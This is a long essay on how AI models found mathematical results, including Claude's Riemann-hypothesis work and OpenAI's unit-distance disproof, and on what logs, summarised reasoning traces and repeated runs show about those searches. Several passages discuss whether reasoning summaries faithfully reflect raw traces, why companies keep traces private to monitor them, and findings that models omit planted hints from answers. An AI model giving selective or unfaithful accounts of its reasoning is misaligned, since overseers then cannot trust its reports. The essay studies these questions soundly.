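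Knuth's retelling has a small gap that may come from such a loss or just from brevity. He mentions only one solution from exploration 20, for m = 4, which has four layers. But the pattern Claude noticed at exploration 30 covers layers 0, 1 and 2, the only layers when m = 3. Exploration 20 therefore probably solved m = 3 as well, but only the original file could confirm this.

Claude wrote most of the log before it knew which approach would succeed, which makes the log better evidence than an account written afterwards. In the entry after exploration 25, for example, Claude dismissed annealing as a source of a general construction, but six explorations later it built one from the annealing result of exploration 20. An account written at the end could easily have presented that result as the breakthrough from the start. The log is weaker evidence if the model can rewrite old entries, so an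 append-only file is safer.

Anyone can check the recorded outcomes by rerunning the programs, which for exploration 27 means following three routes and counting conflicts. Readers can also check the mathematics. Knuth, for example, recognised the serpentine as a classical sequence, the modular Gray code, and corrected a misprint in Claude's formula for it.

Claude's stated reasons are harder to check. Before the near miss it wrote, "don't think in fibers, think directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle", where fibers are the layers and a Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point once. Its next steps fit this remark, since exploration 27 built its routes without using the layers. But rerunning the programs can't show that the remark caused the change. To test that, researchers could restore the model's context at that moment, delete the remark and see whether the model still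 changed direction, but a log of results doesn't contain enough to restore that context.

The entry after exploration 25 reports a true outcome, "SA can find solutions", and gives advice, "Need pure math". Anyone who followed that advice strictly would have ignored the solution that Claude needed.

### What a failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis produced

Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, a few months before the successful one, left a much larger record. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many inputs. The hypothesis is that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line, called the critical line.

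Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session of about a day and a half, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. They didn't prove the hypothesis either, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

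The new result did not come close to proving the hypothesis. In Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the mathematician James Maynard sees no way for such methods to prove it. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would allow exceptions, because a few zeros off the line don't change a percentage of infinitely many.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs with no human editing, traces the result to an earlier failure in the same session. A subagent labelled R4 tried to construct a mathematical object that would prove the hypothesis, and it recorded why it failed. The construction needed a certain quantity to be non-negative, but that quantity was negative along 21–38% of the line in the ranges R4 computed.

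The coordinating copy of Claude did nothing with this for 12 hours. When the user asked for more ideas, it turned R4's obstacle into a question for another subagent, E2. Each pair of zeros off the line should produce one negative value in a certain calculation, so could counting the negative values put an upper limit on the number of such pairs?

E2 found that R4 had studied the wrong object. E2 defined the count correctly and got 0 in every range it computed, so the count placed no useful limit on the zeros off the line. E2 then counted the positive values instead. A zero on the line produces at most one positive value, and a pair of zeros off the line produces one between them.

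Suppose there are 100 zeros and at least 75 positives. Each pair off the line contains two zeros but supplies only one positive, so there are at most 25 pairs off the line, and at least 50 zeros are on it. E2 used prime numbers to show that, in the limit of large heights, there are at least three quarters as many positives as zeros, so at least half the zeros are on the line. Another subagent used a sharper inequality to get a lower bound of two thirds.

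If R4 had reported only that its construction failed, the coordinator would have had little to build on. R4's explanation was partly mistaken, but it was specific enough for E2 to test and correct.

### What the logs recovered, and what they missed

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces E2's log, with most commands replaced by summaries. The coordinator had told E2 to put its reasoning into files, much as Stappers had told Claude to keep plan.md. At 22:31, E2 wrote a test script with an extra column that estimated the share of positive values from prime numbers alone. It gave no reason for adding the column, which turned out to be half of the proof. E2 set out the full argument at 23:48, after about 37 minutes of near-silence.

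The log therefore shows that part of the method was in use 77 minutes before E2 explained it. It doesn't show why E2 added the column, because the exported file contains none of the model's private reasoning. Claude wrote the document's commentary afterwards, didn't guess at the reason, and labeled its inferences.

The log also helps show where the idea came from. A text search of the earlier reports E2 had read found no mention of the main techniques it later used, such as inertia, a way of counting positive and negative values. E2 may have known them from its training data, but it did not copy them from those reports.

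The logs also show that the coordinator misremembered who did what, even though it had received reports from all the subagents involved. It credited a repair in the half-result proof to a reviewing subagent called D, but reviewer A proposed the repair, reviewer B independently noticed the problem, and D made the repair rigorous. It also credited reviewer Y with simplifying part of the two-thirds argument, although another subagent had written that part a quarter of an hour before Y first read it.

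In one case, a file preserved the result itself. The subagent working on two thirds wrote its key inequality and a five-line proof to disk, and four minutes later an infrastructure error stopped it mid-sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof and restarted the same subagent, which finished the argument in 11 minutes. Stappers had lost results in restarts under similar circumstances.

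### What a mathematician did with the result

Live Science traced a breakthrough by the mathematician Youness Lamzouri to this failed attempt. The primary account is Lamzouri (2026), *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, dated 9 September, a month after Anthropic's announcement. The paper starts from the theorem that Claude proved along the way. In the introduction, Lamzouri compares the new proof with Claude's in some detail and mentions none of the 650 failed ideas.

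Lamzouri describes Claude's argument as technically intricate, with a main mechanism that is "not immediately transparent". The new proof replaces Claude's large matrices with a single inequality. It gives the same 67.25% bound for zeros that are both on the line and simple, meaning not repeated. It also gives two results that aren't in Claude's paper: at least 88.76% of zeros are simple, on the line, or both, and the proportion that are simple and the proportion on the line average at least 83.62%.

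The paper also usefully explains a dead end. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. His proof adds up a function over all pairs of zeros and works only if every term is non-negative. Later mathematicians tried to remove the assumption by choosing a better function, but their version still required all the zeros to be extremely close to the line. Lamzouri explains that no function could avoid this, because one that worked wherever the zeros might be would have to be constant. The new inequality bounds the whole sum instead, so individual terms can be negative.

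A record that several functions had failed, without the reason, would have encouraged people to look for another one. The reason shows which requirement has to be dropped.

Lamzouri told Live Science that AI treats a problem like an archaeological site where "you bring in big machines and they extract a treasure", while people dig carefully because they want to know how the treasure came to be there. Ye (2026) did some of that careful work in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, which proves the same bound by combining two older papers and asks whether someone could have done so 26 years before Claude. Knowing that the bound could be proved may have helped both mathematicians, and they could have learned that from the theorem without a log of how Claude found it.

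### Whether records of failure help the next attempt

The first Riemann session left a file of 106 ideas that had passed its own tests, with a paragraph on what each had actually established. The coordinator read the file, concluded that none of the ideas was even a partial proof, and then used it as a list of things not to repeat. According to Anthropic, nothing in the successful arguments came from that earlier session. But some entries described the problem in terms close to those the coordinator later used in its instructions to E2, and we can't tell from the logs whether those entries prompted the idea.

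Knowing why earlier ideas failed helped in checking new work. One subagent studied why all 106 ideas had failed in similar ways, and another built a tool that compared proposals with mathematical systems in which the Riemann hypothesis is false. If an argument would also prove the hypothesis for one of those systems, it must contain a mistake. Most later instructions to subagents required this kind of test.

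Records that mixed results with predictions also misled the subagents. In its instructions for the two-thirds step, the coordinator dismissed the kind of argument that eventually worked and recommended a different one. Another subagent then found that the recommended method couldn't help without unproved assumptions. The subagent that succeeded spent an hour on numerical experiments and followed the results, even though they contradicted the instructions.

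When checking a result, the coordinator often withheld the record. It told the first three reviewers of E2's proof not to read one another's work, and two of them independently found the same gap. Reviewer Y received only the statement of the key inequality and proved it in under two minutes. A reviewer who starts from someone else's proof may repeat its mistakes, so the notes that help a subagent continue a search can make it worse at checking.

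In later work on Knuth's problem, a model did receive the published history. Claude had solved only the odd case. At exploration 24 it found individual solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule, and when Stappers asked it to continue, it eventually couldn't run its own programs properly. In March, GPT-5.3-Codex produced a program for even m from 8 upwards. Ho Boon Suan then asked GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program always works, and included a link to Knuth's note. The model wrote a 14-page proof that Knuth calls "apparently flawless". Nobody ran the same request without the link, so this doesn't show that the history helped.

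None of these cases had a comparison group. OpenAI's test on ARC-AGI-3 puzzles did, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher when it kept its earlier reasoning. But that reasoning included its successes and current plans as well as its failures.

Knuth's problem suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could give one group of runs the log up to exploration 29, a second group the same log without judgements such as "Need pure math", and a third group no log. They could then count how many runs in each group found a general rule, and how many in the first two returned to the solution from exploration 20. They would need a new problem of the same kind, because Knuth has published the answer to this one and newer models may have seen it in training.

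## What published summaries of AI discoveries show and omit

Few readers of an AI-made proof get anything like the log Knuth described. The company that ran the model usually publishes a finished proof, sometimes with a shortened version of the model's reasoning. In May 2026 OpenAI published both for a famous geometry problem, and several mathematicians who studied the proof also commented on the reasoning.

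### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly distance 1 apart when n points lie in a plane. Paul Erdős, who posed it in 1946, conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture.

Erdős's best examples were square grids. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edges has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, all the pairs that were √65 apart are at unit distance. Larger grids allow better choices than 65.

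In effect, Erdős was using the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from other number fields, which are systems that extend the fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements, so the field of numbers a + bi has degree 2. The model used an infinite sequence of fields of ever larger degree. For infinitely many n, this gives at least n raised to some fixed power above 1. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that the power can be 1.014.

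Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* why people had overlooked this route. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one field and take more and more of its elements. Sawin, a contributor, points out that every such field gives the same bound as the grid, so the calculation contains no sign that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor, had tried and failed to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but calls it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

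The finished proof doesn't show what led the model to fields of growing degree, but a passage that Alon and colleagues quote from its reasoning helps explain it. According to the passage, the best arrangements of points can in principle always be algebraic, though perhaps of enormous degree. The passage then raises the possibility that this degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and proposes looking more closely at number fields.

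Arul Shankar, another contributor to the paper, learned from the reasoning that a significant majority of the model's thoughts went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He also learned that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that...". From there it worked methodically towards the proof.

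Shankar infers that the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. A model with good intuition would look for counterexamples mainly when a conjecture is false, while one that habitually attempts constructions would look for them everywhere and sometimes be lucky. Readers can't tell these apart from the record of a single success, but they could from records of the same model working on true conjectures.

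Editing may also partly explain the majority that Shankar noticed. OpenAI describes the reasoning it released as an "abridged version". If Shankar read that version, and it omits more failed proofs than failed counterexamples, it would exaggerate how much of the search went into counterexamples.

### An unexplained choice

The model built its fields as a 3-tower, in which every degree is a power of 3. Alon and colleagues used a 2-tower in their own version of the proof because the notation is slightly simpler. They don't know why the model chose 3. Their only clue is one line of the reasoning about possible "nuisances" for 2-towers that disappear for 3-towers.

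One nuisance that comes easily to mind is that a 2-tower needs an extra condition to guarantee that its fields are totally real, as the proof requires. Totally real means roughly that no way of representing a field as ordinary numbers involves i. Every field in a 3-tower built on the fractions has this property automatically. If someone asked the model today why it had used 3, it might well give this reason. The mathematics would be right, but that one line doesn't specify the nuisance, so nobody could tell whether the model was reporting its reason or supplying a good one afterwards.

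Anyone who tried to infer the model's approach from the mathematicians' version would make at least two mistakes. Besides the 2-tower, their version uses a single well-chosen prime number, an idea Sawin had after reading the model's proof. The model used several primes, which made its argument more complicated than necessary.

In one attempt, the model generated the mathematics in the file that Alon and colleagues call the "AI proof." People then improved the writing with Codex, an OpenAI tool, so even this file is not raw output.

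The reasoning also contains evidence about which earlier work the model used. Melanie Matchett Wood observes in the same paper that the AI proof doesn't cite closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who left out these citations didn't know the work and had found the ideas independently. They can't assume this about a model that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably indicates that the model used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. If it did, the reasoning contains evidence of sources that the people who prepared the proof didn't credit.

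### How much thinking a summary leaves out

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the disproof to ask how efficiently AI searches for ideas. He measures the difficulty of a proof roughly as 2ᵏ + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could try every sequence of k bits.

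Gowers suspects that an expert would need fairly few hints to find this proof. The first would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. The expert might need more hints after that, but many of the remaining ideas were already in the literature.

A model would be searching inefficiently if it needed far more attempts than a person to find the same hints. Gowers sees no obvious sign of this in the chain of thought, but adds that a lot of "actual thought" could lie behind each step presented there.

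Some of that thought could be internal computation that never reached the trace, and some could be text that OpenAI removed. Suppose a model tried 200 constructions before one worked, and the published summary kept 20 of them. A reader would conclude that the search was equivalent to a hint of a little over 4 bits, when the true figure was nearly 8. Gowers's question is about how much the model searched, so abridgement is especially likely to distort the answer.

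Measuring how faithful a summary is requires comparing it with the raw trace. OpenAI's announcements give no figures for how closely its summaries match the raw traces, and outsiders can't check because they have only the summaries. The closest evidence is Young's finding that open models acknowledged planted hints much less often in their answers than in their traces. But an answer isn't meant to summarize the trace, so summaries may be more faithful than answers.

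Researchers could test summaries directly with the same open models. They could collect traces that acknowledge a hint, ask a model to summarise each one, and count how many summaries still mention the hint. They could do the same for sign errors, abandoned methods and near misses. The results would at least indicate what summaries tend to leave out.

OpenAI's next major release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), came with "a model's narration of its thinking process" for each solution. According to Willison (2026), a model wrote the narration from the unpublished reasoning traces, and the narration "reconstructs how the proof came together".

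A narrator with access to the traces is much better placed to explain how a proof was found than a model that has only the finished proof. It can still make mistakes, as the coordinating copy of Claude did about its subagents' contributions. A narrator asked how a proof was found also has a reason to leave out whatever didn't contribute to it, including failures that another researcher would want to know about.

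Companies have given several reasons for keeping raw reasoning traces private. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, user experience, and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Anthropic says that others could train models on Claude's reasoning.

The monitoring argument has some merit, because a company that expected to publish every trace would be tempted to train its models to write presentable ones, which would be worse evidence of what the models were doing. The worry about copying is more convincing for millions of traces than for the one behind a famous proof. None of these reasons explains very well why a company would withhold its prompts, which Willison also wanted to see, unless it considers them a commercial advantage.

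### Attempts that readers never see

Even a complete and honest trace of the unit distance run would omit the other runs. Wood warns that the result doesn't show "all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong, and that people who don't know about those failures can easily draw the wrong conclusions. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems, and this was the result it announced. OpenAI later tested how often its models solve this problem, but that doesn't show how often they produce false proofs for other problems.

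OpenAI's February 2026 entry for First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research-level problems, gave a better view of failures. OpenAI attempted all ten and published every attempt (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely to be correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

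The attempts came from a messy process. OpenAI was still training the model, so different versions solved different problems. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and a later one solved problem 6 two days before the model solved problem 4. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify passages. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT to check and format the proofs, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

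If one of these later runs had kept its whole trace and described it faithfully, it could have reported that a user suggested the strategy, but not that the strategy came from a previous run, unless the user had mentioned it.

Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that suggesting strategies broke First Proof's rules, which prohibit human mathematical input. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. It also added an appendix of prompt patterns and examples, but these "aim to simulate" what its staff had typed. Simulated prompts may help someone use the same technique, but they are poor evidence of how much help the model had with any particular proof.

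Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, told Scientific American that one lesson of the first round was "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results" (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). This difficulty makes human selection a less reliable filter than it sounds. People choosing the best of several attempts may pick the most convincing one, and OpenAI's mistake about problem 2 shows that a wrong proof could convince its own experts.

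In October 2026 OpenAI released far more results, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had tried. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, so there was much less human steering than in February.

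The model therefore produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this "insanely impressive" for major open problems, but well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, the kind of result the unit distance model produced, so this model was not limited to those.

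The total of 4,000 problems partly answers Wood's criticism, but her concern was about false claims, and the total doesn't show how many the model made. The model might have reported failure on most of the other 3,600 or so problems, or it might have written thousands of confident, mistaken proofs that OpenAI then filtered out. Those would be very different models to work with. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Leech and colleagues report that within four days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

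OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of these 372 results, or fewer than 3%. Leech and colleagues complain that OpenAI calls these compressed summaries "reasoning traces". That label could mislead someone who wanted to count the model's wrong turns or check whether it had looked up a key idea. Generalising from the ten to the other 362 is also risky unless OpenAI chose them at random.

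Constantin reports that two of the results didn't follow the standard procedure. One of them, among the most important in the release, rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been. A person edited its write-up to make it easier to read. Someone who learned about the release mainly from this theorem, its most celebrated, could get the wrong idea of how the model usually worked.

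### A proof with no readable paper

By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as certain to be correct as mathematics allows, but readers have very little information about how it was found. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Levent Alpöge released the Lean code on 20 November 2026 with only a four-page note.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains how people checked it. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about a proof of this kind:

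- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the checking?

The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof the next day. None of the four questions is about where the ideas came from, so the answers would be the same if Alpöge had written every line by hand, if Claude had written them all after a single prompt, or if both had copied the proof from someone else.

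The proof apparently came from something closer to a long collaboration. According to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres cites, Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts. A Lean certificate looks the same in both cases. Whether a headline should credit Claude or Alpöge depends on how the proof was produced, and people would need the prompts, the drafts or a log to find that out.

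The code isn't a good guide to the argument either. Alpöge at first said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, that the real length is about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspects most of the material is unnecessary. A strange detour in the code could be an essential step, a leftover from an abandoned approach or padding.

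In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. By their definition, Alpöge's code isn't yet a proof. Their complaint is serious, but it concerns the logical argument, not how it was found. A clear 100-page exposition would satisfy them even if it left out how Alpöge and Claude worked, while a full log of the search might not make the theorem any easier to understand.

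Claims such as "the model found this on its own", "it took one attempt" or "the key idea was new" need evidence from the time of the work, and neither a Lean certificate nor a clear exposition can support them.

### What mathematicians want companies to disclose

In June 2026 a group of researchers published guidelines on AI in mathematics. According to Scientific American, one of their main recommendations was that researchers disclose their use of AI. In August, OpenAI similarly wrote that claiming human authorship of a fully AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the work was done. Both positions are about whether AI was involved, which is much easier to state than what the AI did.

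The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has asked for more than published summaries provide. OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about an advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent one. The group's nine members, who include Gowers and Wood, accept no payment for the work, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. After more than 600 mathematicians and others replied to a survey, the group issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's large release.

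OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the company drew on this advice. It followed some parts much more closely than others.

| What AGMAI recommends | What OpenAI released in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Only the description "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A chain of thought for each result, which may be a summary | Summaries for ten results |
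| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates of computing used, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| A formal proof as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of results |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |

A week was a short time to summarize hundreds of traces, but it should have been enough to copy out the prompts, particularly if nearly every paper needed only one.

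AGMAI also asks labs to clean up the proofs before publishing them, with friendly introductions, precise statements and conventional terminology in place of "wordy reasoning". This would make the proofs far more useful to mathematicians, but it would remove much of what a reader could use to work out how the model found them. AGMAI strongly encourages labs to release the initial outputs as well, evidently for this reason.

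AGMAI also recommends that labs search the literature for ideas related to each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model discovered the ideas independently. This is fair to the earlier authors, but when a lab follows the advice, a citation is no longer evidence that the model used the cited paper. Anyone who wants to know whether the model used a paper, as Wang did about the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, has to look at the prompts and the reasoning.

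AGMAI's recommendations accept a summarised chain of thought without asking anyone to check it against the original, so even a fully cooperative company could publish an incomplete summary. A company worried about copying could give a few outside mathematicians confidential access to a random sample of raw traces and let them publish what the summaries left out. For the unit distance proof, they could start by looking for the nuisances in the raw traces.

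## What repeated independent runs reveal

Even a complete raw trace covers only one run. To find out whether a model usually works that way, people have to give it the same problem several times and compare what it does.

### Eleven runs at one problem

Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven runs by a leading model that could write code. Naskręcki had submitted the problem to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and worked from Epoch's reports on the runs. The answer is a large whole number. Each run used roughly 100,000 tokens of reasoning or more, and only one, which Naskręcki labels "Final", gave the right answer.

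The official solution has seven steps. Naskręcki describes them only in outline, so as not to give the solution away.

| Step | Runs that found it | Runs that found part of it | Runs that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify a simpler underlying structure | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2. Work out a key number | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Recognise that the objects are of a special type | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4. Derive auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 | 4 |
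| 5. Express the count in terms of those objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Determine which cases meet the constraints | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 7. Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 | 9 |

In the first 20–30% of their tokens, all eleven runs computed a quantity from an algebraic structure, tried small cases by brute force, and worked out how two natural ways of counting solutions were related. After that, most runs combined two or three of five strategies. Seven runs broke the main object into simpler parts, five used analytic number theory, five reasoned about the dimension of the space of parameters, five sorted auxiliary objects into classes, and three extrapolated from small cases.

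Three runs ended in numerical guesses that were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high. These runs apparently shared a mistake, so anyone who saw only those three might have wrongly taken their close agreement as confirmation. Two other runs answered zero. One of them was the only failed run to find any part of step 7, the hardest idea, but its final answer didn't show that progress.

Naskręcki wrote the report with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the report's scores don't match its step table. A run earns one point for a full step and half a point for a partial one, so run 1, with three partial steps, should have 1.5 points, not 1. Naskręcki gives 3.4 as the average for the six runs that submitted code, but it is the average for the five of them that failed. Naskręcki also concludes that depth beats breadth, although the "breadth" runs used fewer strategies than the "depth" runs. The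 counts for each step are more reliable than these averages, but they still depend on someone's judgement of what qualifies as finding part of a step.

The successful run may not have been independent. Naskręcki says that every run started from scratch with no memory of the others, but also writes that "every independent iteration" failed to assemble a complete solution, a group that can't include the successful run. If the model had access to the other ten runs during that one, no independent run solved the problem.

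The table adds a little to this doubt. If the steps were independent, only about one run in 93,000 would find all seven at these rates. The steps build on one another, which makes complete success much more likely than that, but help from earlier runs would also explain a complete success. The steps also come from the official solution, so a run that found a different valid route would look like a failure in this table.

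### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 1/11 and k = 11, this is 1 − (10/11)¹¹, or about 65%. A model with that success rate would fail all eleven runs about 35% of the time. One success in eleven runs also gives only a very rough estimate of p, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 41%.

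The same arithmetic applies to solution paths. If a model follows a certain path in 20% of its runs, the chance that eleven runs all miss it is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 14 runs, or 299 if the model follows the path in only 1% of its runs.

Studying how a model solves a problem requires successful runs, which may be rare. At one success in eleven, it takes about 220 runs to collect 20 successes. Naskręcki's table includes only one successful run, so it mostly shows how this model fails.

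d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give a formula that covers both success and variety. Let P be the chance that a run is correct, and let q be the share of correct runs that take a particular path. The expected number of different correct paths in K runs is the sum, over all correct paths, of 1 − (1 − Pq)ᴷ. Suppose there are two such paths, which successful runs take 70% and 30% of the time, and the success rate is again 1/11. Eleven runs will then find 0.78 correct paths on average, so they will often find neither.

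Each further run also turns up fewer new strategies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. They grouped the human solutions posted online into 217 strategies, then asked each model for several strategies per problem. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 184 valid ones, including some that weren't among the human solutions. When the researchers repeated the request twice on 20 of the problems, the four models' total rose from 144 strategies to 167 and then to 177. After three runs, the best model had still found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems. The researchers asked for variety, so the models may have produced more strategies than they would try on their own.

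### Deciding when two runs took the same path

To count paths, researchers must first decide when two traces follow the same one. In one of Yang and colleagues' problems, a child builds towers 8 cubes high from 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, and the task is to find how many different towers are possible. One approach is to put the leftover cube on top and count the arrangements of all nine, which gives 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another is to count the towers separately for each colour of leftover cube and add the results, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

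GPT-5.4 did neither. It started with all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour a tower and subtracted those that used too many cubes of some colour. The researchers grouped this method with splitting by leftover colour. If GPT-5.4 later said that it had split the problem by leftover colour, its account would count as correct under that grouping, though most people would call it false.

Researchers have automated the sorting for large numbers of runs. They collect perhaps 1,000 traces for one question, use software to split each trace into short steps, and group steps that mean the same thing, such as "1 + 2 = 3" and "2 + 1 = 3". Each trace then becomes a route through a map of shared steps. For a coarser map, a language model reads about 100 of the traces and lists the main strategies, with words that signal each one. Software then uses those words to label all the traces.

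Researchers mapped repeated runs of a model on the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A model can convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two. It can also count four binary digits for each of the five 6s, which gives 20, and drop the leading zero to get 19. Many runs switched between these strategies to check their work, so "I converted it to decimal" would be true of those runs but incomplete.

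Grouping solutions by similar wording can badly misjudge which ones share an approach. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people to judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then tested two common automatic measures of how different two texts are. Slightly rewording two solutions that shared an approach could make them score as more different than solutions with different approaches. Solutions with different approaches can also look alike, because they restate the same problem and use the same notation.

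A language model did better as a judge. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, and two people agreed with each other on 80%. Because people disagreed about a fifth of pairs, nobody can say exactly how many paths a set of runs contains.

### Going back to the middle of a run

Comparing whole runs shows which paths are common. To find out which moments mattered in a particular run, researchers use resampling, which means returning to a point in the run's saved text and letting the model continue from there many times.

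In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers by GPT-3.5, tried the most probable alternative tokens at every position, and generated 30 continuations from each. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the model named someone, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. After it wrote "Mia", nearly all the continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967.

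If a user asked this model why it had chosen Mia Sara, it could point to the date of birth. But it could have pointed to the same date if it had chosen Robin Tunney, so the date doesn't explain why it chose Sara over Tunney. The researchers had set the model to take the most probable token at each step, and that token was "Mia". The model had also given "Robin" at least a 5% chance, so with ordinary random sampling it could have answered Tunney instead.

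The researchers found at least one sudden shift of this kind in 63% of answers when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% for general exam questions, 27% for school arithmetic problems and none for a puzzle about coin flips. They studied only 30 questions per task because analysing each answer took about a million tokens.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead. To test a sentence, they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it. They kept only the runs from the second group in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning in its place. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the final answers differed between the two groups. This is the sum of r × ln(r/s) over all answers, where r is the proportion of runs without the sentence that give a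 certain answer and s is the proportion of runs with it that do, and it is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Suppose that, with the sentence "Let me convert this to decimal", 80% of continuations end with the answer 19 and 20% with 20. Without it, 30% end with 19 and 70% with 20. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

In one trace of the question about 66666, the model first headed towards the wrong answer, 20. Its chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it switched to converting the number to decimal. Lanham and colleagues' earlier method of cutting a trace short and demanding an answer would not detect the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

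Across 20 traces from ten problems, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than calculations did. The calculations were often necessary, but the model was going to do them anyway once it had a plan. A good account of a run should therefore mention where the model set or changed its approach.

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. If a model always solves a problem, no sentence can change the answer much, even if it completely changes the steps that follow. They also estimated how much a sentence changes the later steps, which is a more useful measure for such problems.

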